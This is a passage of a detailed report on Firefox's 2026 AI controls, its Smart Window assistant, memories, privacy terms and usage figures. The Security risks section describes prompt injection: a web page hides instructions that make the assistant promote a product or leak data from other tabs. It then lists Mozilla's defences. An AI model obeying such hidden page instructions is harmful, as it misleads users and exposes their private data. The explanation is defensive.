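| Key points in link previews | Firefox writes none | Still blocked | Still blocked |
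| Chatbot sidebar | Gone from the sidebar | Still blocked | Still blocked |
| A new AI feature | Not yet released | Not yet released | Blocked on arrival |

The last row applies only while the master switch is on. Someone who leaves it off and blocks the five features separately gets the same browser today, but Firefox won't block the next AI feature. The two methods look alike on the settings page, so a user could easily choose the one that doesn't block future features.

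A small drawback of keeping the switch on is that Firefox won't tell users when a new AI feature arrives. They can still enable new features selectively, as a commenter called dskoll presumed on the Linux news site LWN, but to find them they have to check the settings page from time to time or read the release notes.

The announcement lists link previews as a whole, but Mozilla's help page mentions only their "key points", the summary that a language model writes. The rest of the preview needs no AI, so it probably still works when the feature is blocked.

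### Phones and workplaces

The AI controls were at first available only on desktop. Two days after the release, zoecharais (2026) wrote in *How to block AI enhancements on IOS?* that they had heard about the switch from a friend and were "genuinely SO excited" to have it, but couldn't find it in any settings tab of the iOS app.

Mobile users had to wait another twelve weeks. Mozilla's *AI controls are here for Firefox mobile* dates the start of the iOS and Android release to 19 May. The controls came with Firefox 151, on the day Google announced several AI products at its developer conference, according to Tech Edition's *Firefox adds AI controls to mobile browsers*.

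The phone versions cover different features. Mozilla's *Control AI features in Firefox for iOS* lists translation and page summaries. Some devices can produce summaries locally, but others may send data to services Mozilla hosts, so blocking summaries can also keep that data on the phone. Mozilla's *Control AI features in Firefox for Android* lists Shake to Summarize, translation and voice search. Blocking all AI features on Android also removes the user from any experiments with them the next time Firefox restarts.

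Organisations also had to wait for the controls. On the day of the announcement, a Mastodon user called mkj asked when they would reach Firefox ESR, the version for organisations, and whether administrators would get a policy for them. Mozilla now documents such a policy for ordinary Firefox from version 149.0.2 and for Firefox ESR from version 153. The policy also covers speech recognition and custom widgets, which were not among the original five features. Administrators can lock a feature as available or blocked, so the employer may make the choice on a work computer.

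### Websites, search engines and extensions

Blocking AI in Firefox doesn't affect the websites people visit. ChatGPT still opens in an ordinary tab, and a search engine can still put an AI summary above its results. Mozilla's AI controls also don't cover the choice of search engine. A Mastodon user called miller posted an example policy for administrators that turned off generative AI with one setting and removed the AI search company Perplexity from Firefox's search engines with another.

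The master switch affects some extensions, the small programs that people add to Firefox. It affects those that use AI provided by Firefox, but not those that send text to an outside AI company. Mozilla's *WebExtensions AI API* describes the trial system that gives extensions access to Firefox's AI. In the ordinary release of Firefox, this system works only if someone changes two settings in about:config, so few people are likely to have an extension that uses it.

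These limits are sensible, because a browser that blocked AI on websites would have to decide which sites people could use. But someone who turns on the switch and then sees an AI summary above their search results might reasonably think the switch doesn't work.

### The AI that Mozilla doesn't count

Mozilla also leaves out what it calls traditional machine learning, "systems that classify, rank, or personalize an experience". An example would be a program that ranks suggested articles by how likely someone is to want them. Mozilla points out that Firefox has contained such systems for many years and technologies like autocomplete are decades old.

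The list of features follows this rule only loosely. It includes tab suggestions, although finding tabs that belong together is largely classification. It also includes voice search on Android, which turns speech into text and has little in common with a chatbot. In practice, Mozilla chooses which features the AI controls cover, and users can't tell from the definition alone whether the switch will block a particular one.

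Mozilla's switch covers roughly the right features for people who dislike chatbots and machine-written summaries. It is less suitable for people who don't want software to study their behaviour, because it doesn't block personalisation, which requires a system to learn something about the user. It does block translation, which needs only the text and the two languages.

The distinction between generative AI and older machine learning matters most to users who want no AI at all. Varma told them they could "use Firefox without AI", which is true only if "AI" means generative AI. They could turn on the switch and believe no machine learning was running when some still was. Mozilla's help page links to separate settings for the older systems, so these users still have to look for controls in several places, as they did for every AI feature before February.

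Mozilla had a good reason not to put everything under one switch, since few protesters had complained about autocomplete and many would have been annoyed to lose it. Mozilla only needed to make its promise more accurate.

### Testing whether it works

Some users did not believe the switch would do what Mozilla said. One forum user expected people to discover that it was "just for show", or that an update would "accidentally" turn AI back on. The user Alarm-Siren replied that Firefox's code is open, so the technology press would soon report any deception. Someone else answered that AI is a black box, and that the only way to be sure a model is working locally is to stay offline.

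That confuses the hard problem of explaining why a model produces a particular sentence with the much easier one of seeing whether a browser is sending data. Another user, Agentvirtuel, suggested checking by disconnecting from the internet and trying Firefox's translation page. If the page still works, the translation must be happening on the computer, but this doesn't prove that Firefox sends nothing when it is online.

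For *Thin Line*, an article in Linux Magazine, Marius Quabeck (2026) ran a series of controlled tests to find out what the switch does. He used Wireshark, a program that records the data a computer sends and receives. Browsers encrypt most of this data, so a recording alone shows which servers Firefox contacts but not what it sends them. Quabeck therefore decrypted the traffic as well. He counted six features instead of Mozilla's five, apparently because he listed link previews twice.

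This is a good way to answer the question heise had raised in December, whether the switch would block connections or only hide buttons. It can't detect a local model that runs without sending anything, so a full check would also have to cover what Firefox does on the computer.

Quabeck wrote that he had uncovered problems "not confined to a single browser or company". But he was also investigating how Firefox handles trackers and advertisements, so the remark doesn't show that the switch failed.

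### What people thought of the design

Many people liked being able to choose individual features. In a highly rated comment under MacRumors' *Firefox Getting New Controls to Turn Off AI Features* (2026), one reader said that this was how things should work and hoped other companies would copy it. In an LWN comment, *Appreciating the nuance in configuration*, josh (2026) was "not at all a fan" of the AI features but was glad that people could block everything except translation. A single switch for all the AI features would have made them choose between putting up with all of them and losing one they used.

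mkj was "cautiously optimistic" because users would no longer have to dig through about:config or worry about what the next upgrade would do. On Mastodon, rzeta0 gave Mozilla "credit where credit is due", but was staying with LibreWolf because of Firefox's telemetry and advertising partnerships. Techlore was optimistic too, though it wanted to keep an eye on which features Mozilla turned on by default and how quickly it added them.

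Other people wanted no AI in Firefox at all. When Mozilla told users that they had asked for more control and the company had listened, no11 replied, "No, we told you we didn't want AI in Firefox." RonL, a retired engineer who had used Firefox since the beginning, didn't care that the AI could be turned off. RonL planned to move to a browser with a firm stance against AI, and might stay only if Mozilla gave up AI altogether.

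The controls even made some users trust Mozilla less. Tazer_Silvascar learned from the announcement that Firefox's translation feature was AI and felt deceived. They wrote that they had no proof the features were really off and would have to trust Mozilla: "until you implemented this, I did. Now I don't." Mozilla was being more open than before, but people who had used translation for years without thinking of it as AI could take the new label as an admission that Mozilla had misled them.

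Much of the forum thread was an argument between users. One of them, s_hentzschel, said that the controls gave everyone what they wanted, and that it was selfish to demand the removal of features other people used. An opponent countered that it was selfish to put AI in everyone's browser, since people who wanted it would not suffer from "clicking two buttons to install an extension". Either option took little effort, and the two users disagreed about what belongs in a browser and whether the people who want AI or those who don't should have to change their setup.

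### The "accountability sink"

The most ambitious criticism was *Firefox's AI Kill Switch is a Trap* (Youssuff Quips, 2026), an essay published on 9 February on the blog that also interviewed Kontos. Its author, who goes by yoasif, has contributed recordings to Common Voice, Mozilla's public collection of speech. yoasif had tested the switch in Nightly, found that it worked as expected, and was glad that it would spare people from being nagged, but objected to its effect on the debate.

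yoasif called the switch an "accountability sink", something that absorbs or obscures the consequences of a decision so that "no one can be held directly accountable". In December, people were asking whether Firefox should become an AI browser at all. Two days later, Mozilla promised an off switch, and the discussion turned to whether features were opt-in. Once the switch exists, anyone who uses AI in Firefox has chosen it, and anyone who dislikes it can turn it off. Either way, the user is responsible, and nobody asks why Mozilla built it.

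Blocking AI leaves many of Mozilla's decisions in place. The sidebar still promotes five chatbots from other companies to users who haven't blocked AI, and none of the five is open source. According to the essay, Enzor-DeMeo would not tell the Guardian how much Mozilla's partnerships with AI companies were worth. The essay also describes how Mozilla began overwriting volunteers' work on its support site, which Firefox's settings do not control, with text from Google's Gemini. The Japanese translation group disbanded as a result. Its leader, marsf, had contributed to more than 1,000 articles over 20 years.

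yoasif's best example is a poll about the switch itself. Mozilla staff asked people on Mastodon how it should treat translation, and told them that Firefox's translation models were trained on open data. In the poll, 49% said that people should be able to turn translation back on while other AI stayed off. But Youssuff Quips found that Mozilla's main source of training text was OPUS, a collection made up mostly of material without a permissive licence, much of it copied from copyrighted websites. When others pointed this out, Mozilla apologised but said "we don't think it impacts the results".

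Mozilla may have been right about the result, because people who like having an option would probably still want it. But Mozilla had no way of knowing. Some people object to AI mainly because of how companies get their training data, and Mozilla had given them false information about this.

In the essay, yoasif also argues that Mozilla is distributing big companies' chatbots when it could be developing a better, open alternative. yoasif thinks this is the same mistake Mozilla would have made in 2009 by adding Chrome Frame to Firefox. Chrome Frame was a Google plug-in that ran Chrome's engine inside Internet Explorer. With it in Firefox, websites would have needed to work only with Chrome's engine, and Mozilla would have had little reason to keep developing its own.

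The comparison is limited because Mozilla had a competitive engine to protect in 2009, but it has never had a large language model that could compete with ChatGPT. yoasif also exaggerates the money available for one. In the essay, yoasif describes Mozilla putting $1.4 billion into AI, about the size of its entire reserves, but its 2026 AI budget was roughly $130 million, including grants and investments in other companies.

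The main argument also has a gap, because people can still hold Mozilla responsible when there is a switch. The essay itself criticises Mozilla's partnerships and training data a week after the announcement. Without a switch, Mozilla would have made the same decisions and users would have had less protection from them.

yoasif is more convincing about how Mozilla talks. In September, Mozilla described the use of AI as "just that, personal", and told readers that "the only person telling you how much AI you need should be you". That is a fair answer to someone who finds a chatbot button annoying. It is no answer to the volunteers whose articles Mozilla overwrote, or to writers whose work is in the training data, because they were objecting to something Mozilla had done, and their own browser settings had nothing to do with it.

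## Smart Window, the AI assistant Mozilla released in 2026

Smart Window is the browsing assistant that Mozilla announced in November 2025 as AI Window. It was the first major AI feature to reach desktop Firefox after the AI controls, so it tested Mozilla's promises about choice and privacy. Mozilla largely kept its promise of choice, because users must sign in and accept extra terms before using the assistant, and the master switch blocks it. Whether Mozilla kept its promise of privacy is harder to judge. Most of Firefox's earlier AI features ran on the user's computer, but Smart Window sends questions, and often the text of web pages, to Mozilla and then to an outside AI company.

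### A new name and a gradual release

By the time Windows Report published its *Early first look*, Mozilla had renamed the feature Smart Window in Firefox Nightly. The new name leaves out "AI", but Mozilla still lists the feature under AI controls, where people who want to block it are likely to look.

Mozilla released Smart Window to the public as a beta, an unfinished version that ordinary users can try. According to Mozilla's *Get started with Smart Window*, it would roll out gradually, starting in the United States and Canada with Firefox 150, and people could join a waiting list for early access. It's FOSS tried the beta in May and told readers not to panic that Firefox was becoming AI-only. A switcher in the title bar moves between the Smart Window and an ordinary "Classic" window without reloading tabs.

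### What users must accept

Smart Window works only on desktop computers and requires a Mozilla account. Users must be at least 18 and must accept Mozilla's *Smart Window Terms of Use* (2026), dated 21 April, along with a separate privacy notice. The terms and privacy notices for Firefox and for Mozilla accounts also apply, for a total of six documents.

One clause resembles the licence clause that caused an uproar in February 2025. Users keep ownership of what they give the assistant, but grant Mozilla a "perpetual, irrevocable, worldwide license" to use, modify, adapt or share it, "solely as necessary" to answer them. The 2025 licence was neither perpetual nor irrevocable. The purpose is narrow, so Mozilla couldn't use the clause to sell someone's questions or train a model on them. But it is odd to need a permanent licence to answer a question in a few seconds, and Mozilla had good reason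 to expect objections to such wording.

The terms also make users promise that they have all the rights needed for Smart Window to use their "inputs", defined as whatever the user provides or selects. If that includes a newspaper article open in a tab, most people can't honestly make that promise.

Mozilla warns that the assistant may give wrong or offensive answers, has no judgement or expertise, and should not replace professional advice. Mozilla can withdraw the feature at any time. It also limits how much each person can chat in a day, and the limit resets at midnight Eastern Time.

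### Blocking it

Smart Window, like Firefox's other AI features, can be blocked in AI controls. Mozilla says it "will already be blocked" for anyone who had turned on Block AI enhancements. Mozilla had promised in February that this setting would also block future AI features, and Smart Window was the first one big enough for many people to care.

Whether Smart Window is opt-in still depends on the definition. It does nothing until the user signs in and agrees, which is stronger consent than clicking a chatbot button. But it appears in Firefox's menu unless the user blocks it, and its code comes with the browser, so it fails the stricter tests some protesters had proposed.

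### What the assistant can do

The assistant can summarise a page, compare products in several tabs, halve a recipe or set a quiz on an article. It can also search the user's history, so someone can ask for all the Denver hotels they looked at last week. The chatbots in Firefox's older sidebar have no access to browsing history or open tabs.

In the spring, Mozilla said the assistant could not click buttons, fill in forms, buy anything, change settings or "act independently in any way". By late November, Mozilla said in its privacy notice that the assistant could perform "certain actions on your behalf", such as closing or organising tabs, when asked. Antipov (2026) reported in *Очистили историю в Firefox?* ("Cleared your history in Firefox?"), written for the Russian site SecurityLab, that Mozilla was preparing to let Smart Window fill in forms and restore earlier browsing sessions.

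Smart Window can now reorganise people's tabs, as Kontos had warned an LLM would, though only at the user's request.

The most detailed review came from OMG! Ubuntu (2026), which tested an unfinished version in March. The reviewer asked about their own website, which they had written since 2009, so they could easily spot mistakes. The assistant answered most of the pointed questions by running a Google search and reading the top results. Its answers mainly rephrased what Google's results page already showed and were padded with confident inferences that "often lacked substance". This was one person's test of an early build, but it raises a fair question about what people gain in return for the data they send.

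### What happens to a question

Mozilla's privacy notice describes what happens when someone asks Smart Window about things they have looked at, such as which tent was the lightest of those they viewed over the past week.

1. A small model on the user's computer decides whether the question calls for a chat or an ordinary web search.
2. For a chat, the assistant looks through the titles and addresses of pages in the browsing history. It opens the ones about tents in the background and copies the relevant content into the prompt, the text that the model will receive.
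3. It adds any memories that seem relevant, such as "Researches local hiking trails". If the question involves a place, it may also infer where the user is.
4. Firefox sends the whole prompt to a Mozilla server, which forwards it to the company running the chosen model.
5. If the model doesn't know enough to answer, Mozilla sends a query to a search partner and returns the results to the assistant.
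6. The answer appears in the chat with a list of the memories used, and the user can run the question again without them.

When a user asks a question in the sidebar, the assistant automatically uses the page they are viewing, and they can add other tabs. It can't access private windows, passwords, payment information, files on the computer or "unread emails". It can presumably read an email that is open in a tab, as it would any other page.

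| Who | What they receive | What they keep, according to Mozilla and its partners |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox, on the user's computer | The question, pages, history and memories | Chats and memories |
| Mozilla's server | The full prompt, directly from the user's browser | No chats, unless the user agrees to share them |
| The company running the model | The prompt, sent from Mozilla's internet address | Nothing |
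| The search partner, if needed | A query without personal identifiers | Not stated |

Mozilla's server acts as a proxy that hides the user's IP address and browser from the AI company. Mozilla's *Is Smart Window safe and private* concludes that the AI company "cannot directly identify you or your location". That is true of the connection, but the prompt can still reveal who or where the user is. If the user asks for a summary of a page that contains their name, the model receives the name. A question about nearby restaurants may include the location that the assistant inferred.

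The proxy also hides nothing from Mozilla, which handles the full prompt and requires an account. Firefox's public code doesn't show what happens on Mozilla's servers, so users have to trust Mozilla to delete what it says it deletes.

If the assistant treats the question as a search, the proxy doesn't protect the user's privacy. Firefox may reword the query using memories, open pages or earlier chats, then send it to the user's normal search provider, whose privacy policy applies. If Firefox's memories include a user's interest in veganism, typing "restaurants" might send Google a search for vegan restaurants.

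### Choosing a model

In March, OMG! Ubuntu found that Smart Window offered three models, labeled "Fast" (Google's Gemini Flash Lite), "Flexible" (Alibaba's Qwen3) and "Personal" (OpenAI's GPT-OSS). Although choice was the feature's main selling point, the selection screen showed only the labels, and users had to open the settings to learn which company had made each model.

The reviewer asked each model where it was running. Qwen3's answer was Alibaba's cloud service, GPT-OSS's was OpenAI's servers, and Gemini's was only that Google had trained it. The reviewer was right to be unsure about these answers, because a model usually has no information about whose computers it runs on, and anyone can download and host Qwen3 or GPT-OSS. The answers therefore don't show that Alibaba or OpenAI received any Firefox user's questions.

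Users can also connect their own model, and prompts then go straight to it instead of through Mozilla's server. Someone who runs a model at home can keep their chats away from AI companies, though Mozilla warned in March that local models might not work properly. If another company runs the model, the user loses Mozilla's proxy and has to rely on that company's privacy policy.

### How memories work

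Memories are short notes about the user's interests and habits, such as "Plans trips to Austin" or "Follows WNBA league standings". Firefox bases them on browsing history from both Smart and Classic windows and on chats with the assistant. According to Mozilla's *Memories in Smart Window*, Firefox sends this history to a Mozilla server, which writes the memories, returns them to the user's computer and keeps nothing.

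Firefox may use up to 60 days of browsing or 3,000 items, whichever comes first, to create the first set of memories. It updates them after the user visits at least 30 new pages, sends at least 10 messages, or clearly starts browsing different subjects. The updates stop while Smart Window is closed, but when it reopens, Firefox can use whatever the user browsed in the meantime. Ordinary browsing can therefore reach Mozilla's server even if the user deliberately switched back to a Classic window for it.

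Mozilla writes that the data "is not accessible to Mozilla", and in the next paragraph that its servers "briefly process" it. Both can be true if nobody at Mozilla looks at the data, but the first phrase could easily make readers think that the history never leaves their computer. Techlore's writer seems to have had a similar impression, calling Smart Window "a good approach" because it "stores context locally" and doesn't sync it to Mozilla's servers. That is correct about storage, but making the memories still involves sending the history off the computer.

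Mozilla filters out some memories about health, money and legal matters, but it doesn't say that Firefox leaves pages on these subjects out of the history it sends.

Memories expire after a while unless the user's later activity suggests they are still relevant. Users can also delete them, but several controls do less than people might expect.

| What the user does | What it stops | What continues |
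|---|---|---|
| Clears browsing history and chats | New memories based on the deleted items | Existing memories stay |
| Turns memories off for one chat | Memories affecting answers in that chat | The chat can still produce new memories |
| Turns off learning from browsing and chats | All new memories | Existing memories still affect answers |
| Deletes all memories | The use of those memories | New ones form if learning is still on |

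Someone who wants no memories must turn off both kinds of learning and then delete the existing memories. Antipov emphasised that clearing the history isn't enough, a useful warning because people often clear it to remove traces of what they did. But the article's subheading called the memories an "undeletable" imprint of a person's online life, even though the text explained how to delete them.

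### Memories from before Smart Window was on

The review in OMG! Ubuntu is best known for its account of the assistant's list of memories. The list drew on searches and website visits "going back months", though the reviewer had expected it to contain things the assistant had learned since they turned it on. Firefox had not notified them beforehand that it would use this history, and they called this the creepiest part of Smart Window.

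According to the reviewer, Mozilla said this was a mistake and promised to change the set-up process so that memories would come only from activity after the user opted in. The reviewer called this "obviously the right fix".

Mozilla doesn't seem to have made that change, at least not in full. According to its help page in May, Firefox could still use up to 60 days of "recent activity" the first time, and Antipov reported the same limit in September. Mozilla may have decided that an assistant with no information about its user makes a bad first impression, and that a limit and a clearer explanation were enough. That would be defensible, but it differs from what the reviewer says Mozilla promised.

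The review also went too far in saying that Firefox had shared the reviewer's history with "third-party AI models", which one passage said included Alibaba's. The reviewer had seen old activity in the list but had not traced where the data went. Mozilla says that its own servers create the memories and that outside models receive only the memories and pages relevant to a question.

The stronger claim spread widely anyway. In *Firefox's beta feature "Smart Window" shared browsing and search history*, Beep posted the review to a technology forum on Lemmy, where it had 838 upvotes and 178 comments about two months later. Few of those people can have been affected, because the feature was still off by default even in beta versions. But the story confirmed what many critics had expected, that Mozilla would do slightly more than it had asked permission to do.

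It is still not entirely clear whether users have to opt in to memories. On one help page, Mozilla describes what happens "if you turn on learning from your activity", which suggests that they do. On another, it tells people who don't want memories to untick two boxes, which suggests that the boxes may be ticked by default.

European law requires a company to have a valid ground for using personal data, and Mozilla's privacy notice gives two for Smart Window's memories. The first is consent, when users ask Smart Window to remember something or deliberately tell it about themselves. The second is "legitimate interest", which allows a company to use data without asking if its reasons outweigh the effect on the person. This seems to cover notes that Firefox infers from someone's browsing, the part that most alarmed people. So although users opt in to Smart Window as a whole, Mozilla doesn't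 seem to rely only on consent for those notes.

### Security risks

Mozilla warns that people may ask AI assistants for harmful things, that the assistants may give harmful or false answers, and that no safeguard can prevent this completely. It tests models with prompts designed to provoke bad answers and measures how often the models refuse. Smart Window also has instructions to avoid harmful content, and it adds a disclaimer to answers about medicine, money or law.

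Prompt injection is a different kind of risk because the attacker is someone other than the user. A language model receives its instructions and the web page as one stream of text, and can confuse the two. For example, a shop could hide a sentence in its page telling any AI that reads it to call the shop's tent the best. A user who asked Smart Window to compare five tents might then get the shop's advertisement presented as neutral advice. An attacker might also try to make the assistant reveal information from another tab.

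Mozilla has three main protections:

- It reduces the number of places where an attacker can hide instructions, for instance by limiting the length of the tab titles it sends to the assistant.
- It keeps track of whether a conversation has involved private data or pages that might be hostile, and restricts what the assistant can do when it has.
- It uses techniques to help the model tell instructions from data.

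The second is probably the most valuable because it can limit the damage even after an attack has manipulated the model. The third is useful but can fail because it still depends on the model. Mozilla gives no figures for how often any of them works.

At first, the best protection was how little the assistant could do. If it can't click, buy or fill in a form, a malicious page can't use it to spend the user's money, though the page can still mislead them. Closing the wrong tabs would only be a nuisance. Letting the assistant fill in forms would be much riskier, because a hidden instruction could try to make it send out private data through one.

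### The Mistral partnership

On 16 September, Mozilla and Mistral announced that Smart Window would offer Mistral's Small 4 model. The model became available in the United States and Canada, and the beta expanded to France with support for French. Mozilla said it chose the model after testing its performance, including in several languages, and that people could still pick others. *Bonjour! Firefox Smart Window Users Now Get to Use a French AI* (Rudra, 2026) also describes Small 4 as an addition to the existing models.

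Mozilla presented the deal as a defence against a few companies controlling the browser, the search engine and the AI model all at once. The argument has some merit, because Mistral, unlike Google, has no big browser of its own, and Firefox users can compare the two companies' models and switch.

But Mozilla also wrote that it could "integrate and recommend Mistral without removing user choice". Recommending a model is a mild form of pushing it, and Enzor-DeMeo had said Mozilla had no incentive to push one. Neither company said in its announcement whether one had paid the other.

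Kontos objected to the partnership's privacy policy in a series of Bluesky posts, raising what he called a "warning flag". He did not repeat the details in his blog post of 18 September.

Mistral says that partners like itself "agree to zero data retention", and Mozilla says that nobody trains models on what people do in Smart Window. If both companies keep their word, Mistral doesn't keep users' questions after processing them. But neither announcement includes the contract, so users can't see how Mozilla would check this or what would happen if Mistral broke the agreement.

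The privacy notice allows Mozilla itself to process browsing data and content to maintain and improve Smart Window, partly on the legal basis of legitimate interest. Temporary experiments may involve additional data. Mozilla promises never to keep chat logs without permission and to give notice of any experiment that materially changes how it handles people's information. These limits are meaningful, but a cautious user might have preferred Mozilla to ask before using any browsing data to maintain or improve the product.

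All of this applies to other companies' models as well as Mistral's. Smart Window had offered models from Google, Alibaba and OpenAI for months, and a prompt containing someone's browsing history is just as sensitive whichever company receives it. Mozilla does not appear to have replied to Kontos publicly.

### Where it stood in December 2026

Mozilla kept working on Smart Window through the summer and autumn. On 18 August, *Firefox updates Smart Window, a new in-browser AI assistant* (Dotson, 2026) covered a new version. On 24 September, *Firefox Smart Window Expands in Beta With Built-In AI Assistant* (Linuxiac, 2026) reported a wider release of the beta, which was still optional.

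Smart Window still appears to be a beta in early December, eleven Firefox versions after its first release. The current version, Firefox 161, came out on 24 November, according to *Firefox 161 release notes for developers (Stable)* (2026) on MDN, Mozilla's reference site for web developers. Mistral expected Smart Window to reach the United Kingdom and Germany before the end of 2026, while Mozilla promised only "additional European expansion" by then.

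## How many people used the switch, and what Mozilla concluded

Six months after Mozilla released the AI controls, Anthony Enzor-DeMeo wrote in an essay on his own website, dated 25 August 2026, that about 1% of Firefox users had turned AI off completely and 3% had turned off particular features. "Almost nobody used it," he wrote. But he did not conclude that the protesters had been wrong, and Mozilla went on to make control over AI part of its advertising.

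### The August essay

Enzor-DeMeo called the backlash "a gut punch" and added, "Frankly, I deserved it." He had told interviewers that the AI features were optional. He wrote that if someone had asked him beforehand what could go wrong, mentioning AI "would have been last on my list". That is surprising, because he was running Firefox in November, when complaints about AI Window filled Mozilla's forum.

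He thought the figures showed that most people valued features such as translation. He reported that people were more likely to turn off features that "felt closer to generative AI", but gave no numbers for individual features. He called "AI" a trigger word with no agreed definition, and thought people were divided partly because generative AI creates things. He classed translation as machine learning rather than generative AI, although Mozilla's help page lists it among the generative features that people can block.

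The figures also can't show that most people valued translation. People can leave a feature on without using it, and someone who reads only English pages may never have seen Firefox offer to translate one.

Enzor-DeMeo warned against taking the low numbers as proof that people love AI. "They don't," he wrote. He had spent a year talking about trust, but now thought he had been "only half right" because trust starts with control. He said Firefox users had taught him that being able to opt out mattered most, even if few people did.

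This is generous to his critics but also convenient for Mozilla. If a quarter of users had blocked AI, he could have said Mozilla had given them what they wanted. It is hard to think of a result that would have counted against the switch, so the figures are weak evidence for his conclusion, even if it is right.

### What 1% and 3% could mean

*A Browser's Perspective* (Mansfeld and Inden, 2026), a set of Mozilla slides from July 2026, put Firefox's monthly active users at about 200 million. "Almost nobody" could therefore still be millions of people, since 1% of users would be 2 million and 3% would be 6 million. Two million is about 2,000 times the number of replies in the AI Window thread, the largest of the forum protests.

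These estimates are rough because Enzor-DeMeo did not say which users he was counting. Mozilla's 200 million includes people on phones, who had no AI controls until 19 May. If he divided by all users, the percentage among people who had the setting was higher. If he counted only desktop users, 1% was fewer than 2 million people. Mozilla's chart of monthly users counts "clients", roughly copies of Firefox, so a person who has it on two computers may be counted twice.

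He also gave no dates beyond "the months following the launch". The 1% could be everyone who ever turned on the switch, or only those who still had it on at the end of that period.

It is also unclear whether the 3% includes the 1%. If the groups are separate, 4% of users, or 8 million people on the same base, blocked something. Someone who turned on the master switch and then allowed translation could be counted in either group.

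Enzor-DeMeo didn't say how many people use the AI features, which is the most useful missing number. Mozilla presumably has some idea. If 1% of users block all AI and 30% chat with an assistant, Mozilla has good reason to keep building. But if only 1% chat with an assistant, the two groups are the same size and almost everyone else is indifferent.

### People missing from the figures

Many people never change a default, as Enzor-DeMeo pointed out in his Reddit comment in December. Varma told Fast Company Middle East that people stay with the browser that came with their computer because it is good enough and "there's just never a reason to question the default." To be part of the 1%, a user had to know that the switch existed, care enough to look for it and turn it on. If Mozilla had blocked AI by default, probably few people would have unblocked it, and a critic could have written that almost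 nobody wanted AI.

Some of the strongest objectors may also be missing from the count. Anyone who left Firefox before February never had the chance to use the switch. People who had already turned off the AI features in about:config had less need for it. Organisations on Firefox ESR did not get the controls until later in the year.

Others want a browser without the AI code. Lewis, who deleted that code from Firefox in the summer, had called in July for the makers of Firefox forks to maintain a shared version independent of Mozilla. This led to a project called base browser. She and a small group of volunteers have written patches for it that delete AI and other features they consider hostile to users. She doubts that there is enough money or labour to keep the project going and is "well prepared to lose this battle". A count of people who turned on the switch in Firefox would not include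 users of such a browser, however few they are.

Relying on telemetry, the usage data that Firefox sends to Mozilla, could distort the result more. Enzor-DeMeo did not explain how Mozilla got its figures, but they likely came from telemetry, which users can switch off. Those who do probably care more than average about privacy and may be much more likely to block AI.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that Firefox has 10,000 users and 5% of them, or 500 people, send no telemetry. If 1% of the other 9,500 have blocked AI, Mozilla counts 95 people. If half of the 500 have blocked it too, Mozilla misses another 250. The true total is then 345 out of 10,000, or 3.45%, although Mozilla measured 1%.

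The result depends heavily on how the invisible users behave. All the numbers in this table are invented except the measured 1%.

| Users who send no telemetry | Share of them who block AI | True share of all users who block AI |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 1% |
| 5% | 10% | 1.45% |
| 5% | 50% | 3.45% |
| 5% | 100% | 5.95% |

Mozilla also counts active Firefox users through a separate "daily usage ping". The ping contains no information about what people do in the browser, according to Mozilla's *Manage daily usage ping data collection settings in Firefox*. Mozilla could therefore count someone who sends only this ping as a user without knowing their choice about AI. If Mozilla divided the number of people it saw blocking AI by that larger total, its percentage would be lower still.

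The measured figure could also be too high, because some people may have turned on the switch out of curiosity, or blocked translation because the offers annoyed them, without objecting to AI. But most of the likely distortions make the figure too low. Correcting for them could raise it from 1% to several per cent, though getting anywhere near a majority would take much more extreme assumptions. Most Firefox users have probably not blocked AI, but it is much less certain that they want it.

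### What Americans told Pew

To support his warning, Enzor-DeMeo cited a survey by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers of 5,119 US adults, with a margin of error of 1.6 percentage points. Pew carried out the survey from 17 to 23 February, finishing the day before Mozilla released the AI controls, and published it in June.

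Enzor-DeMeo quoted the survey correctly. The share of adults who use chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in 2026, and 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Pew changed the chatbot question slightly, asking in 2024 whether people had ever used one and in 2026 whether they ever do. The older wording should have led more people to say yes, so the change probably didn't cause the increase.

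The share of Americans who lacked confidence in companies was also 59% in 2024. Over 18 months, many more Americans started using chatbots without trusting the companies that make them any more than before. That fits Enzor-DeMeo's point that people can use a technology, or leave it switched on, without liking where it comes from.

Other answers support him more directly. Gottfried and colleagues report that 11% of chatbot users enjoyed using them "a great deal" and 25% "a fair amount", while another 25% enjoyed them not too much or not at all. Among all adults, 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly and 71% expected it to make their personal information less secure. Adults under 30 were the most likely to expect AI to harm society, although younger people use chatbots more than older people.

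Pew also asked people to name the first type of AI that came to mind. The most common answer was chatbots, at 29%, and translation was not among the categories Pew listed. This may explain why Mozilla's translation feature drew so little anger before the AI controls labelled it as AI.

The survey is less useful as a guide to Firefox users because Pew did not ask about browsers or off switches and interviewed only Americans. Firefox is unusually popular in parts of Europe and accounts for nearly 12% of human web traffic in Germany, according to TechnologyChecker's *Firefox Market Share Q3 2026* (2026). Still, about half of US adults don't use chatbots, and six in ten of those gave lack of interest as a major reason. That is roughly 30% of adults, far more than the share of Firefox users who blocked AI. Most of these uninterested adults would probably see no need to block a chatbot they could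 ignore.

### Firefox's usage in 2026

Mozilla's own count of Firefox users doesn't seem to have fallen, which suggests that the backlash didn't drive away a large part of them. In January, Mozilla (2026) described a chart in which monthly users, on desktop and mobile combined, stayed mostly flat at around 200 million from 2021 onwards. The July slides gave the same figure, but rounding could hide a loss of several million people.

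Estimates of market share are harder to interpret. In June, PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that StatCounter's estimate of Firefox's share, apparently on desktop computers, had fallen from 5.88% to 3.79% in less than a year. Mozilla employees replied that ad blockers can stop StatCounter from counting Firefox users. PiunikaWeb pointed out that people use ad blockers in other browsers too, but said the fall was too gradual to be alarming.

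By September, StatCounter's desktop figure was 6.11%, higher than before the drop. TechnologyChecker compares it with data from Cloudflare, which counts requests to the websites it serves and can filter out most automated traffic.

| Period | StatCounter, desktop | Cloudflare, all devices |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 5.88% | not given |
| July to September 2025 | not given | 3.85% |
| Start of October 2025 | 4.45% | not given |
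| Mid-November 2025 | 3.86% | not given |
| January 2026 | not given | 3.70% |
| May 2026 | 3.79% | 4.07% |
| September 2026 | 6.11% | 3.64% (provisional) |

The two companies measure different things, so their levels should differ, but in May they also disagreed about the direction. StatCounter put Firefox near its lowest point, while Cloudflare put it at its highest of the year. StatCounter's figures are not credible evidence that the AI announcement caused a collapse up to May, or that Firefox made a strong recovery from May to September, because its desktop share is unlikely to have grown by more than half in four months.

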